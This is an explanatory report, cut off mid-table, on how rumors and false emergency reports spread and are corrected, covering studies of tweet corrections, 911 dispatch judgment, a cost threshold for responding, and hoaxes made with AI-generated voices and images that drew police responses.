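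The two rumors that bystanders could check each drew a larger share of corrections than the tank rumor. Anyone standing outside the Rote Flora or the hospital could see that nothing was happening, and left-wing groups on Twitter were quick to say so. A user who saw a picture of a tank would have had to call the army to check it, and the tank rumor drew the most tweets expressing uncertainty. Jung and colleagues therefore advise journalists and authorities to concentrate on rumors that the public can't check for itself, which could help an agency with too few staff to answer every rumor.

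Even many corrections may not reach the people who saw the rumor. The tweets spreading the Rote Flora rumor came mainly from far-right users who were delighted by the supposed raid, while left-wing users posted most of the corrections. Few accounts connected the two groups, and the most important was that of the news channel n-tv. Individual users also rarely replied to the person who had spread a rumor, and instead told their own followers that it was false.

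### Why old posts outlive their correction

An article in the newspaper BILD helped spread the story of the blinded officer. BILD later removed the false claim from the article but did not post a separate tweet about the change. Tweets linking to the article stayed up, and people who had read the first version probably never learned that it was wrong. Anyone who shared the link after the change unknowingly shared the corrected version.

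Researchers call the continued sharing of a debunked rumor the echo effect, and it can happen without anyone being stubborn. Starbird and colleagues note that a message loses its connection to its author, time and original context as people pass it along. Someone who receives a screenshot of a post at midnight can't tell that its author withdrew it hours earlier.

Deletion removes only some of these posts. For the G20 rumors, the share of false tweets that later disappeared ranged from 1.2% for the satirical story to 37% for the hospital attack. The figure for the firecracker rumor was 33%, mainly because Twitter suspended one very active user rather than because people chose to delete their tweets. That user's four tweets had been shared by 82 others.

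### When denials made a shortage worse

In late February 2020, some Twitter users in Japan claimed that the pandemic would cause a toilet paper shortage. Factories had plenty in stock, but deliveries couldn't keep up with demand and many shops temporarily sold out. Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues (2021), in *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption*, tried to work out how much of the buying came from the rumor and how much from the denials.

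The researchers collected 4.5 million tweets from February 21 to March 10 and sorted the most retweeted ones by hand. To estimate how many people might have seen each kind of tweet, they compiled lists of the followers of everyone who retweeted those tweets.

| Kind of tweet | Distinct tweets | Users who retweeted | Possible viewers who saw only this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of a shortage | 8 | 712 | 311,345 |
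| Denials | 229 | 332,881 | 112,440,832 |
| Reports of empty shelves | 42 | 18,264 | 2,974,369 |

About 361 times as many possible viewers saw only denials as saw only the rumor. The total for denials must count some people more than once, because it is larger than the 97 million accounts that the team collected. Most people who heard about the supposed shortage on Twitter therefore first learned of it from a denial.

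For sales, the team used an index based on the tills of 1,200 supermarkets:

S = (sales on a given day ÷ sales 364 days earlier) − 1

The index compares each day's sales with sales on the same weekday 52 weeks earlier. A value of 0 means normal sales and 1 means double. The index averaged about 1 over the 19 days and peaked on February 28.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate each day's index from the number of people who could have seen each kind or combination of tweets. Because these numbers tend to rise and fall together, the researchers combined them into a few uncorrelated components before fitting the regression. It accounted for 94% of the variation in sales.

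In this model, a person who saw only the rumor had about 117 times the effect on sales of a person who saw only a denial. But 361 times as many people saw only a denial, so that group's total harm, as measured by the index, was about three times as large.

People who believe a denial of a shortage probably still rush to buy because they also learn from it that other people fear a shortage. They then have a reason to shop before those people empty the shelves. If enough readers reason this way, shops run out, as the false report claimed, even though the factories have plenty of stock.

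The team also simulated people retweeting fewer denials. Sales fell, and were lowest with no denials at all. The researchers then tested a rule that people pass on a denial only if they have already seen the rumor. They report that this lowers the total sales index by 40.4%, but that figure compares a simulation with real sales. Compared with the team's own simulation using the actual rate of denials, the reduction is about 30%.

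These results don't mean that agencies should keep quiet, because denials began to reduce sales when the researchers made the rumor more contagious. This happened once roughly 2% to 3% of the people who had seen only the rumor retweeted it, compared with 0.186% in reality. Denials are therefore most likely to backfire when few people have heard the rumor and when learning of it, even from a denial, gives people a reason to act. A false report of a hospital attack doesn't meet the second condition, since a person who believes the denial has no reason to rush to the hospital.

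The case for harm is also weaker than the close fit suggests. The regression uses 19 days of data from one episode. Empty shelves could have prompted people to post denials, in which case the buying caused the tweets. The model leaves out television and newspapers, which were also covering the story, and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe made a public appeal for calm. Iizuka and colleagues have good evidence that denials vastly outnumbered the rumor and that sales rose alongside them. It is plausible that the denials caused most of the extra buying, but their data can't prove it.

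### When the false report comes from the authority

On January 13, 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The warning told people to seek shelter immediately and said this was not a drill. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the findings of an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications networks.

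The night supervisor wanted to surprise the incoming staff with a drill during the agency's shift change, but the day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing staff and wasn't there to oversee it. At 8:05 am the night supervisor phoned the warning officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill", which wasn't in the script. One officer, who later reported hearing only that sentence, chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. The prompt was the same for tests and real alerts, and no colleague had to approve the message.

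| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, and staff realize that the alert has gone out |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:10 | The agency tells Pacific Command and the Honolulu police |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission |
| 8:20 | It posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
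| 8:24 | The governor retweets it, having been unable to do so earlier because he didn't know his password |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 | They call FEMA, which agrees within a minute that the correction qualifies |
| 8:31 | An official starts creating the correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends it to phones, televisions and radios |

The agency knew within two minutes that the alert was false but took another 36 to tell everyone who had received it. The delay came almost entirely from a lack of preparation, since nobody had to investigate anything or persuade a skeptical public. The agency had never considered that it might send a false alert, so it had no procedure or ready-made message for correcting one.

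The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from sending the alert again, but it didn't erase the warning from phones or announce that the danger was over. The agency issued no public correction for the next eight minutes, while so many people phoned that some couldn't get through. The post at 8:20 reached people who were checking social media, whereas the alert had set off phones in people's pockets. The correction lag was 13 minutes to the first public correction and 38 minutes to the first one sent through the same systems as the alert.

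In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one officer believed the threat was real. The FCC planned to recommend this requirement, along with a written procedure for sending corrections over the same systems as the false alert. Hawaii adopted a two-person rule and prepared a correction template within weeks.

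The episode may also have done longer-term harm. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, warned Congress that it had damaged the credibility of alerts, which could be dangerous in a real emergency. An official account can stop other people's rumors only as long as the public believes it.

### Notes written by the crowd

Social media platforms have also tried to attach corrections to false posts. On X, volunteers can write a short "community note" explaining what is wrong with a post. Other volunteers rate the note, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This deals with the problem of old posts, because the note stays with the post wherever people share it on X, though not when they share a screenshot.

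Notes seem to slow the spread of the posts they're attached to. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment on the platform that found up to 34% fewer reposts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that notes reduced reposts by an average of 303 for posts with one image, 312 for posts with one video, and 137 for posts with only text. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the greater popularity of posts with pictures. This is encouraging for emergencies, where false reports often come with a dramatic image. The University of Rochester reports that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post when its note was public than when it wasn't.

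The main weakness of Community Notes is that they arrive late. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) reports a median of 9.7 hours before somebody wrote the first note, and raters still had to approve it. By comparison, the Lakemba rumor in Sydney was essentially over after 80 minutes. The 2025 analysis of reposts even found signs that a late note may draw attention to a stale post.

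Slow notes may also explain why two studies by the same researchers appear to conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes the first as finding that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and the later one as finding no effect on engagement with misinformation. Suppose a note appears after a day, when a post has already received three quarters of the reposts it would get without a note, and cuts the rest by 61%. The note then prevents only about 15% of the total, which can be hard to detect in the overall figures.

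Ordinary replies are much faster than notes. The first fact-checking comment appeared a median of six minutes after a misleading post, and in more than 99% of cases before anyone had written a note. But nobody vets these comments, and posts that never attracted a note also received about nine each on average by the time a first note would typically appear. In *The Power of the Crowd*, Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025) tested such corrections in experiments in Germany, Italy and the UK. Corrections from other users reduced belief in false posts, but mistaken corrections also reduced belief in true ones. In an emergency, a mistaken reply that there is no fire could be as dangerous as a false report of one.

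AI now writes many of the Community Notes on X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), which describes X's own system, cites a report by the publication Indicator that eight AI bots write half of the notes. People still decide which notes the public sees. According to the paper, AI writers have made the system faster and increased the number of notes that reach the public.

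A field test of a single AI writer had more mixed results. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters approved 13% of the AI's notes for public display, compared with 18% of those by humans, but they rejected fewer of the AI's notes as unhelpful (about 1%, compared with 4%). The AI did better than roughly 85% of individual human writers, many of whom rarely get a note approved. Among the notes that were displayed, those by humans appeared sooner, after a median of 5.9 hours. These figures cover misleading posts in general, and corrections are needed much faster in a disaster. Software can draft a note within minutes of a false evacuation order, but the note will still appear too late if the volunteers who have to rate it are unavailable.

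## How do responders decide whether to act on an unconfirmed report?

Responders usually have to decide before any correction exists. Most emergency services send somebody by default if a call might be genuine. Emergency managers and information officers are more cautious about reports they find on social media, partly because they have too few people to check those reports.

### How a call becomes a category

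Jessica Gillooly, a researcher who has worked as a 911 call-taker, divides the call-taker's judgment into three steps. The call-taker extracts information by asking questions, interprets the answers, and classifies the incident by choosing a type from a fixed list. Each type has a priority, which affects how many police cars go and how fast they drive. The call-taker has to choose a type because the dispatch software can't simply pass on the caller's account.

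Gillooly (2020), in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public*, traced these steps in the recording of one well-known call. On July 16, 2009, Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Black professor at Harvard, came home from a trip abroad, found his front door jammed, and tried to push it open with his driver's help. A woman outside called 911 and said she didn't know what was happening. She said an older woman had noticed two men forcing their way in, but that she had seen two suitcases and the men might live there.

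The call-taker asked the caller whether she thought the men were breaking in, and she said she had no idea. When he asked whether they had kicked the door, she said they had pushed it. He asked what the suitcases had to do with anything, apparently missing that she had mentioned them as a sign of innocence. He then asked which apartment the men "broke into", and she suggested again that they might live there and have had trouble with the key. The call still went out as a possible break-in, although the call-taker could have chosen a lower-priority type such as "suspicious" or "citizen assist".

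The dispatcher told officers that two suspects had barged into the home and had suitcases. Only the word "possible" conveyed the caller's doubt, and the suitcases now sounded like part of a burglary. Sergeant James Crowley drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there, and he arrested Gates after a heated exchange.

Gillooly acknowledges that nobody can know whether a calmer dispatch would have prevented the arrest. One call is also too little evidence to estimate how often call-takers exaggerate, but she cites research from 1971 to 1997 in which officers at some centers downgraded 20% to 40% of crime calls once they reached the scene. Those figures are old, and some of the downgraded calls may have been serious incidents that ended before the police arrived.

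### How the call-taker's judgment reaches the officer

It is hard to measure whether a call-taker's label changes what officers perceive. Calls labeled high-priority tend to be more serious, so officers would often agree with the label even if they ignored it. *Lights and Sirens* (Gillooly, 2022) addressed this problem by studying a dispatch center in southeast Michigan where calls reached call-takers more or less at random. The study covered 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults.

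Some of the center's 31 call-takers gave high priority to the same types of call much more often than others did. Gillooly could therefore compare similar calls that differed mainly in who answered. This instrumental variable approach uses a chance event (who picks up the phone) to separate the effect of the label from the seriousness of the incident.

An officer was about 42 percentage points more likely to rate a scene high priority if the dispatch center had done so, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's summary (2024). The effect was strongest for mental health calls. Police were six times as likely to rate these calls high priority when an "alarmist" call-taker had classified them, compared with twice as likely for assaults.

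These results suggest that an officer's conclusions at the scene depend partly on what the call-taker thought. This weakens one of the main safeguards against false reports, which is independent confirmation by the officer.

The study measured codes in a database, not what officers did, and the Council says more research is needed on whether calmer classification would reduce the use of force. The method also assumes that call-takers influence officers only through the priority label. If call-takers who rate calls highly also write more alarming notes, some of the effect comes from the notes.

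An experiment by Paul Taylor, which Gillooly describes, shows how dangerous a wrong detail can be. Officers in a firearms simulator responded to a possible trespassing. Dispatchers told one group that the man might be holding a gun and the other that he was talking on a cell phone. In the video, he pulled a phone from his pocket. Officers told about a gun shot him at about ten times the rate of those told about a phone, 6% of whom shot him.

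### When in doubt, send somebody

Call-takers tend to treat uncertain reports as serious because underestimating an incident can have much worse consequences than overestimating it. Gillooly compares their reasoning to a minimax strategy, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Police officers in an older study distinguished being wrong from being "disastrously wrong", and call-takers often learn in training that sending too much help is merely wrong. A call-taker who underestimates an incident may also face discipline or a lawsuit.

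The unofficial motto of call centers is "When in doubt, send a car out", according to the history *How the Public Became the Caller*. Almost the same rule appears in Contact Center Pipeline's *9-1-1 at Risk*, a 2026 trade article by a former 911 professional who now works for a supplier of emergency call systems.

This rule still holds despite hoaxes, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026). The report presents a survey of 766 people in emergency communications, which the alliance ran with the professional association APCO International between December 2025 and January 2026.

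| Swatting incidents in the past year | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| 1 to 5 | 473 |
| 6 to 10 | 100 |
| More than 10 | 68 |
| Unable to say | 60 |

About 84% of respondents had dealt with at least one swatting incident. That is probably higher than the share of all US centers that have, because people who had experienced swatting had more reason to answer the survey, and several respondents may work at the same center. Many centers had no written procedure for suspected swatting, so the response depended on who was on shift. Caller ID was little help, with 549 respondents naming faked numbers as an obstacle to verification.

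More structured questioning could make call-takers' decisions more consistent. Gillooly notes that medical dispatchers often use scripts, and that at some centers they correctly coded 98.5% of calls about an "obvious" or "expected" death, though these are unusually clear cases. A script would have stopped the Cambridge call-taker from improvising questions about a break-in, but call-takers can't use one to determine whether a consistent caller is lying.

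### Reports that nobody phoned in

Emergency managers plan and coordinate the response to larger incidents. *Engage and Mobilize!* reports a survey of 153 people in the field, more than 75% of whom said their agency used social media daily or weekly. Nearly half of the respondents were in the United States and over a third were in Portugal. The paper came out in 2025, but the survey ran from March to September 2022, before generative AI was in wide use. The researchers recruited partly through LinkedIn, which may have attracted people who were already comfortable online.

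Agencies often used social media to publish information rather than to monitor posts, and fewer than 20% of responses about its purpose mentioned continuous monitoring. When asked for the most critical barrier to using it in an emergency operations center, 36% of respondents chose a lack of staff or management support and 29% chose unverified information. An agency with nobody free to check posts will have more unverified ones. Over 60% of the answers about job roles described people doing more than one job.

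The researchers also interviewed 11 practitioners, five of whom described working out the location behind a post as a critical problem. One county agency replied to people to ask where they were, but many didn't want to tell the government. Pictures and video were particularly useful because they showed how deep the water was or whether it had entered houses. Synthetic media could make this kind of evidence less reliable.

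Public information officers have similar staffing problems. In a small community, the officer may be a volunteer, the emergency manager, or someone from the police department, as Mitcham, Taylor and Harris (2021) explain in *Utilizing Social Media for Information Dispersal during Local Disasters*. Spotting rumors in time requires constant monitoring. Mitcham and colleagues propose that local organizations report rumors to a single coordinator, who would send out a correction for all of them to share. This would help a small agency spot more rumors, but the framework is untested.

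Some rumors also discourage people from asking for help. After the 2023 wildfires on Maui, social media accounts claimed that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026). An information officer who overlooks such a rumor may notice that fewer people are applying but not know why.

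Even official accounts can be hard to reconcile. As Hurricane Harvey approached in 2017, Houston officials told residents that there was no evacuation order, while the governor of Texas encouraged them to consider leaving. Residents could not have decided whether to leave just by checking that a message came from a real official.

Kenyan agencies had a similar problem during the four-day siege of Nairobi's Westgate shopping mall in September 2013, in which 67 people died. Simon, Goldberg and colleagues (2014) collected 67,849 tweets for *Twitter in the Cross Fire* and found that there were too many official accounts to follow easily. The police account was nine days old when the attack began. On the fourth day, the people running several of the accounts met over WhatsApp and agreed to keep their messages consistent. Tweets from the public helped responders understand the situation and assess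 the threat, but some misinformation went uncorrected for two days.

Digital volunteers, who are outside the disaster area, can take over part of this work. *Designing for the Deluge* (2014) describes them filtering and mapping posts about the disaster. Some have formed lasting organizations, such as Virtual Operations Support Teams, which first appeared in 2011 and monitor social media for emergency agencies. After the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria, the Portuguese team worked out the locations of people asking for help online.

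Agencies didn't immediately trust these volunteer teams. In *Engage and Mobilize!*, one volunteer says the group had to earn its credibility without any official backing. Agencies find it easier to rely on Community Emergency Response Teams, whose members are local residents with standardized training. In one American state, members photograph local conditions and send the pictures to their fire departments, which pass them to the transportation department. The fire departments already know who these members are, so they don't have to identify the source as they would with a stranger's photograph.

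### The case for "good enough" information

Responders never have complete information, so demanding certainty from social media can be a mistake. Tapia, Moore and Johnson (2013), in *Beyond the trustworthy tweet*, interviewed representatives of large international relief organizations about their use of social media. Tapia and Moore later argued, according to Castillo's summary in *Big Crisis Data*, that disaster organizations routinely work with "good enough" information but hold social media to a higher, even unreasonable, standard.

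One view is that responders should ask whether a report is reliable enough for the decision they face and whether it will arrive in time to matter, since even a perfect map of flooded streets is useless once the water has gone down. During Hurricane Sandy, high school students drove around their New Jersey neighborhoods and tweeted what they saw. Someone who followed the tweets at FEMA's coordination center told Federal News Network that staff there considered them the best intelligence they had. He wasn't sure how much FEMA used them in its decisions, because of doubts about their validity.

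People under greater pressure seem to accept this trade-off. Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms are local volunteer groups that provide aid during the country's civil war. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) surveyed 89 members about generative AI. Of these, 65.2% agreed that it could be useful in fast-paced work, but only 41.6% agreed that its information was usually accurate, and 70.8% said its output usually needed checking.

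The double standard between calls and social media posts is partly justified, because a call-taker can question a caller, whereas a post may be a copy of a copy whose author can't be reached. The evidence needed also depends on the action. A single tweet may justify sending a patrol car to look at a bridge, but announcing that the bridge has collapsed requires more evidence because it could send thousands of drivers onto another road. One interviewee in *Engage and Mobilize!* said that state agencies had to confirm information from social media before displaying it to the public.

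A more serious objection is that a low standard invites hoaxes. If any plausible story brings armed police, people will make up stories to send them to someone's door. The Public Safety Threat Alliance reports that online groups sell swatting attacks for about $50 to $75 each, far less than the response is likely to cost.

Asking for more proof would deter some of these callers. But it could hurt genuine callers more than skilled hoaxers, because a frightened person may give confused answers while a hoaxer can prepare a script. Whether a higher standard is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from acting on a false report and from dismissing a real one.

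### The dispatch rule

A short calculation makes this comparison exact. Let p be the probability that a report is true, C_f the loss from a needless response, and C_m the loss from a missed emergency. The losses can include money, injuries and anything else that matters, as long as both are measured in the same units.

If the service responds, it wastes the trip only when the report is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C_f. If it stays put, it does harm only when the report is true, so the expected cost is pC_m. Responding is better when

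pC_m > (1 − p)C_f

Adding pC_f to both sides gives p(C_f + C_m) > C_f, and therefore

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Suppose a needless response costs 1 and a missed emergency costs 99. The threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The service should go even if it is 98% sure that the report is false. For 1,000 such reports, the totals are:

| Genuine reports | False reports | Cost of responding to all | Cost of ignoring all |
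|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 49,500 |
| 50 | 950 | 950 | 4,950 |
| 10 | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| 5 | 995 | 995 | 495 |

If missing a genuine emergency is 99 times as harmful as responding to a false report, responders should act unless false reports outnumber genuine ones by more than 99 to 1. The Public Safety Threat Alliance counts more than 850 verified swatting calls about US schools in the 2023–24 school year. Suppose there were exactly 850 and call-takers couldn't distinguish them from genuine calls. Police should still respond to every call if at least nine genuine ones came in over the same period, since the ratio would then be about 94 to 1. A missed school shooting would surely be more than 99 times as harmful as a wasted trip, so even fewer genuine calls would justify responding to all of them.

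Hoaxes can do a lot of damage, and each one adds to the burden of responding, but ignoring the calls would still do more harm. A warning sign such as an odd voice or missing background noise rarely justifies ignoring a call, because it would have to lower the probability of a real emergency below 1%, and few signs are that reliable.

### What the rule leaves out

A needless response may do little harm on a quiet morning but leave nobody for a real emergency on a busy night. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a genuine call will come in while the last free crew is away, and that the delay would cause a loss of 50. The expected loss from the delay is 10, which raises C_f from 1 to 11. The threshold becomes 11/(11 + 99), or 10%. A service with few crews therefore has good reason to be more skeptical of the same call than a service with many.

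A needless response can also harm people who never called. Police cars speeding to a high-priority call endanger pedestrians and other drivers (Gillooly, 2019). In a swatting attack, officers arrive at a quiet home expecting violence, and the resident doesn't know why they are there. If the service counts only fuel and staff time, it will set C_f too low.

In February 2026, a caller told a law enforcement agency that he had just shot his wife. Deputies found nothing wrong at the address, which belonged to a gaming company employee who had been swatted before. A record of the earlier attack would have been a good reason to approach the house carefully, though it couldn't have ruled out a real shooting.

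The rule's largest omission is that it covers only whether to respond, while a real service can send one patrol car, a medical crew or a full tactical team. The same calculation works for each step up. Suppose sending a tactical team instead of a patrol car adds 20 to the expected harm if the report is false and prevents 30 if it is true. The team is worth sending only when p is above 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. With these invented numbers, a report that is 10% likely to be true justifies a patrol car but not a tactical team.

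Some cities now have unarmed teams for mental health crises, but dispatchers often send police when in doubt, according to Vital City's *The Devil Is in the Details (of 911 Dispatch)*. This default can obscure the choice of whether to act on an unconfirmed report.

The rule also assumes that somebody knows p. A call-taker can only make a rough guess, and the Michigan study suggests that the guess depends heavily on who answers the call. This variation matters a great deal for how officers behave when they arrive, but less for the decision to go, because 5% and 50% are both well above a 1% threshold.

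Officers need to know how doubtful a report is. Contact Center Pipeline advises call-takers to send help for a suspicious call but to tell the crew what is uncertain. Gillooly suggests adding a box to the dispatch software that call-takers could tick when a caller is unsure. She argues that passing on the caller's doubts might have prevented the police shooting of 12-year-old Tamir Rice. The caller had said that Rice was "probably a juvenile" and that his gun was "probably fake", but the dispatcher didn't tell the officer.

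## What happens when AI-generated calls and images reach emergency services?

Police have stopped a car at gunpoint, flown helicopters and searched a river in response to apparently AI-generated voices and images. Some hoaxers lied to the emergency service directly, but in most documented cases they fooled a relative, who then called for help in good faith. A call-taker's questions can sometimes expose a lie, but they are nearly useless when the caller believes the false report.

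### Synthetic voices that call the police

Torswats was a user or channel on the messaging app Telegram that offered swatting attacks for money. It also posted recordings of false emergency calls made with computer-generated voices, according to *Incident 524* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. In one call from February 2023, a panicked-sounding man told a police department that he wanted to confess to a crime and had placed explosives in a school. Reported targets included high schools, private homes, streamers, businesses and police departments. Some calls led to lockdowns, searches or an armed response.

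The voice probably didn't have to be very convincing, because a service that follows the dispatch rule will send officers to a reported bomb at a school even if it thinks the call is probably a hoax.

The Torswats case is weak evidence that AI makes hoax calls more convincing. Swatting already worked with human voices, and the database doesn't identify the voice tool, which may have been ordinary text-to-speech software. The synthetic voice has a clearer effect on the investigation afterwards, because investigators can't hear the hoaxer's own voice on the recording.

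Still, in a call like this the call-taker can question the hoaxer, who has to keep the story straight. In the cases that follow, the hoaxer never spoke to the emergency service.

### Pictures of an intruder

In the fall of 2025, a prank spread on TikTok and other platforms. People sent a parent, partner or friend an AI-generated picture of a "homeless man" inside their home and pretended he had got in. Many posted the frightened reaction online. Some recipients called the police.

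| Place | Reported cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Dozens of call-outs | Police searched for burglars, at least twice by helicopter |
| Salem, Massachusetts | Three incidents | Police found that everyone involved had believed the break-in was real |
| Round Rock, Texas | Two 911 calls | Police found that teenagers had sent the pictures to their parents |
| Yonkers, New York | "A few" | Officers drove with lights and sirens until someone revealed the joke |
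| Poole, England | One 999 call | Police sent an emergency response after a daughter fooled her parent |
| Anhui, China | One call | Officers rushed to the scene and found no intruder |

The Dutch figures come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1272*, which says that children made the clips and that police used TikTok to ask them to stop. The database also lists an Irish case in which similar images reportedly caused panic and false emergency calls. Police1's *'AI homeless man prank'* describes the calls in Round Rock and Poole.

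The callers' reports varied. In Salem, one person thought a relative had picked up a hitchhiker who was now threatening them (Najib, 2025, *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank*). In Anhui, a woman sent the picture to her husband while he was out at dinner to "test his reaction", and he called the police immediately (Zhu, 2025, *AI 'Homeless Man' Prank in China Triggers Police Response*).

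Someone who plays this prank can end the emergency with one phone call, but has a reason to wait if the point is to film the reaction. In Yonkers, officers turned back only once everyone had realized it was a joke. The police there worried that if they arrived before then, they would rush into the house looking for an intruder, and the only person inside might be a teenager who had no idea anyone had called 911. This is much the same danger as in a swatting attack, although here nobody wanted the police to come.

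The call-taker in these cases hears a frightened parent say there is a strange man in the house, and usually has no picture to examine. Even a perfect test for AI-generated images would help only if the call-taker knew an image existed and could get it.

### Faked kidnappings and a faked suicide attempt

In September 2025, a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, called emergency dispatch and said that a man was holding a gun to her mother's head and demanding money. He had called her from what looked like her mother's number, and she had heard her mother's voice in the background. The City of Lawrence's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Hit Lawrence* (2025) describes the police response.

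Officers learned that the woman's brother had received the same call and that the mother wasn't answering her phone. They used a location-sharing app to trace the phone to her workplace. As they prepared to surround the building, the phone began to move. Officers spotted the mother's car with a man and a woman inside and made a high-risk stop, in which police draw their weapons, order the people in the car to walk backwards toward them, and handcuff them. Both complied. The mother had been giving a man she knew a ride to pick up his car.

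The Lawrence police tried to check the report, but everything they found was as consistent with an ordinary working day as with a kidnapping. The brother's account seemed to be independent confirmation, but the same scam had produced both reports. A woman at work may not answer her phone, and she may leave the building with a man, but once officers believed she was a hostage, each of these facts seemed to support the story.

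Police in Montana found a better way to check a similar call. A woman there believed for about 15 minutes that a kidnapper had her daughter, because the caller ID showed the daughter's number and the voice sounded identical. Her sister secretly dialed 911. Moneywise reports that police told the family to contact the daughter's workplace, which confirmed that she was there. The city's account of the Lawrence case doesn't mention a call to the mother's employer. There may have been a good reason not to call, since a ringing phone could alarm a real gunman.

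On July 17, 2026, a resident of Boone County, Missouri, received a call that displayed their daughter's name and number. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615*, an AI-generated imitation of the daughter's voice said she had been kidnapped at gunpoint, and a second voice demanded a ransom. Officers had to find the daughter in person, and she was safe in Jefferson City, unaware of the call. The authorities reported no payment and no arrest.

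Fabricated images have also triggered police responses. In 2026, a man in Qinghai, in western China, tried to frighten his wife with an AI-generated photo that appeared to show him attempting suicide in the Yellow River. Police launched a full-scale search and later detained him, according to the OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai*. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, a student in Class 11, the second-to-last year of school, used AI-generated pictures of injuries to fake his own kidnapping and get money from his father for online gaming debts. Police mobilized before he was found safe, according to the OECD's *Indian Teen Uses AI-Generated Images to Fake Kidnapping for Ransom* (2026).

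The last two cases rest on weaker evidence than the one in Lawrence. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents and uses AI to summarize them. Its summaries of these two cases leave out how long each search lasted and how many people took part.

### Why questions don't expose an honest caller

Call-takers check for signs that a caller is making something up. A driver who mistook steam for smoke would pass those checks, and so would a woman whose daughter has just sent her an AI-generated picture of an intruder. Her fear is genuine, and a warning that false reports are a crime won't deter her, because she doesn't think she is making one.

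In a made-up example, 100 people report an intruder. Of these, 50 are right, 25 are lying, and 25 have believed somebody else's fake. After questioning them, the call-taker is satisfied with 96% of the sincere callers, whether or not they are right, and 20% of the liars.

| Caller | Calls | Calls that pass the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere and right | 50 | 48 |
| Lying | 25 | 5 |
| Sincere but deceived | 25 | 24 |

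The questions remove four fifths of the lies, but 29 of the 77 calls that pass (38%) are still false. If liars had made all 50 false reports, only 10 would have passed, and 17% of the calls that passed would have been false.

Tougher questions from call-takers wouldn't solve the problem. A caller tricked into reporting a burglar believes the same thing as a caller with a real burglar in the house and gives the same kind of answers, so any test of sincerity would turn away both at the same rate.

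Asking how the caller knows is more useful for the call-taker. A parent who has only seen a picture will probably say so, but that doesn't show that the report is false, because a child hiding from a real burglar might also send a picture. John Burke, a police captain in Salem, told *Good Morning America* that officers don't know at first whether such an incident is real and have to treat it as if it might be.

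### The bridge in Lancaster

A fabricated picture can also stop a service without anyone making a call. On the night of December 3, 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in northwest England. No damage was reported, but a picture soon appeared on social media that seemed to show Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, partly destroyed.

Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30, according to Abo Marq (2025), in *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*. It immediately stopped all trains over the bridge and sent a team to inspect it. The team found the bridge intact, and the line fully reopened at around 02:00. A BBC reporter also went to the bridge and saw no damage. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that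 32 passenger and freight services were delayed.

Abo Marq says Network Rail fell for the hoax, but the government gives a different account. In a written answer to Parliament, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the transport minister Lord Hendy said that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, "such as a call from a member of the public". Its staff stop or slow the trains and send someone to look, while checking the report against other evidence, including cameras, train drivers' reports and sensors on the structure. On this account, staff only had to think the picture might be real, and the earthquake had made that much more plausible.

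Naomi Owusu, who runs the live publishing company Tickaroo, told the newspaper Metro that there should be a clear process for verifying such pictures before anyone acts on them, or lines will close for no reason. She also pointed out clues in the picture, such as a missing metal fence that someone who knew the place would expect to see.

Her proposal would work well if the check took a minute or two, but if it took as long as an inspection, trains would keep crossing a bridge that might be about to collapse. Owusu herself said that none of the clues proved the picture was fake, and a controller after midnight could hardly have risked a train on the evidence of a missing fence. Network Rail's order seems right for a bridge. Owusu is more persuasive about speed, because a good camera pointed at the bridge could have shortened the closure without putting anyone at risk.

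The hoax did limited harm partly because it happened at night. A rail expert told the BBC, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025), that most trains on the line at that hour are freight or sleeper trains, and that sleepers run slowly enough to make up lost time. The same picture in the morning rush would have delayed far more people, but Network Rail would have had at least as much reason to stop the trains.

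### What followed in law

The legal consequences in these cases were mostly light or absent.

| Case | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Qinghai river search | Police detained the man who made the picture |
| Anhui intruder picture | Police warned the woman |
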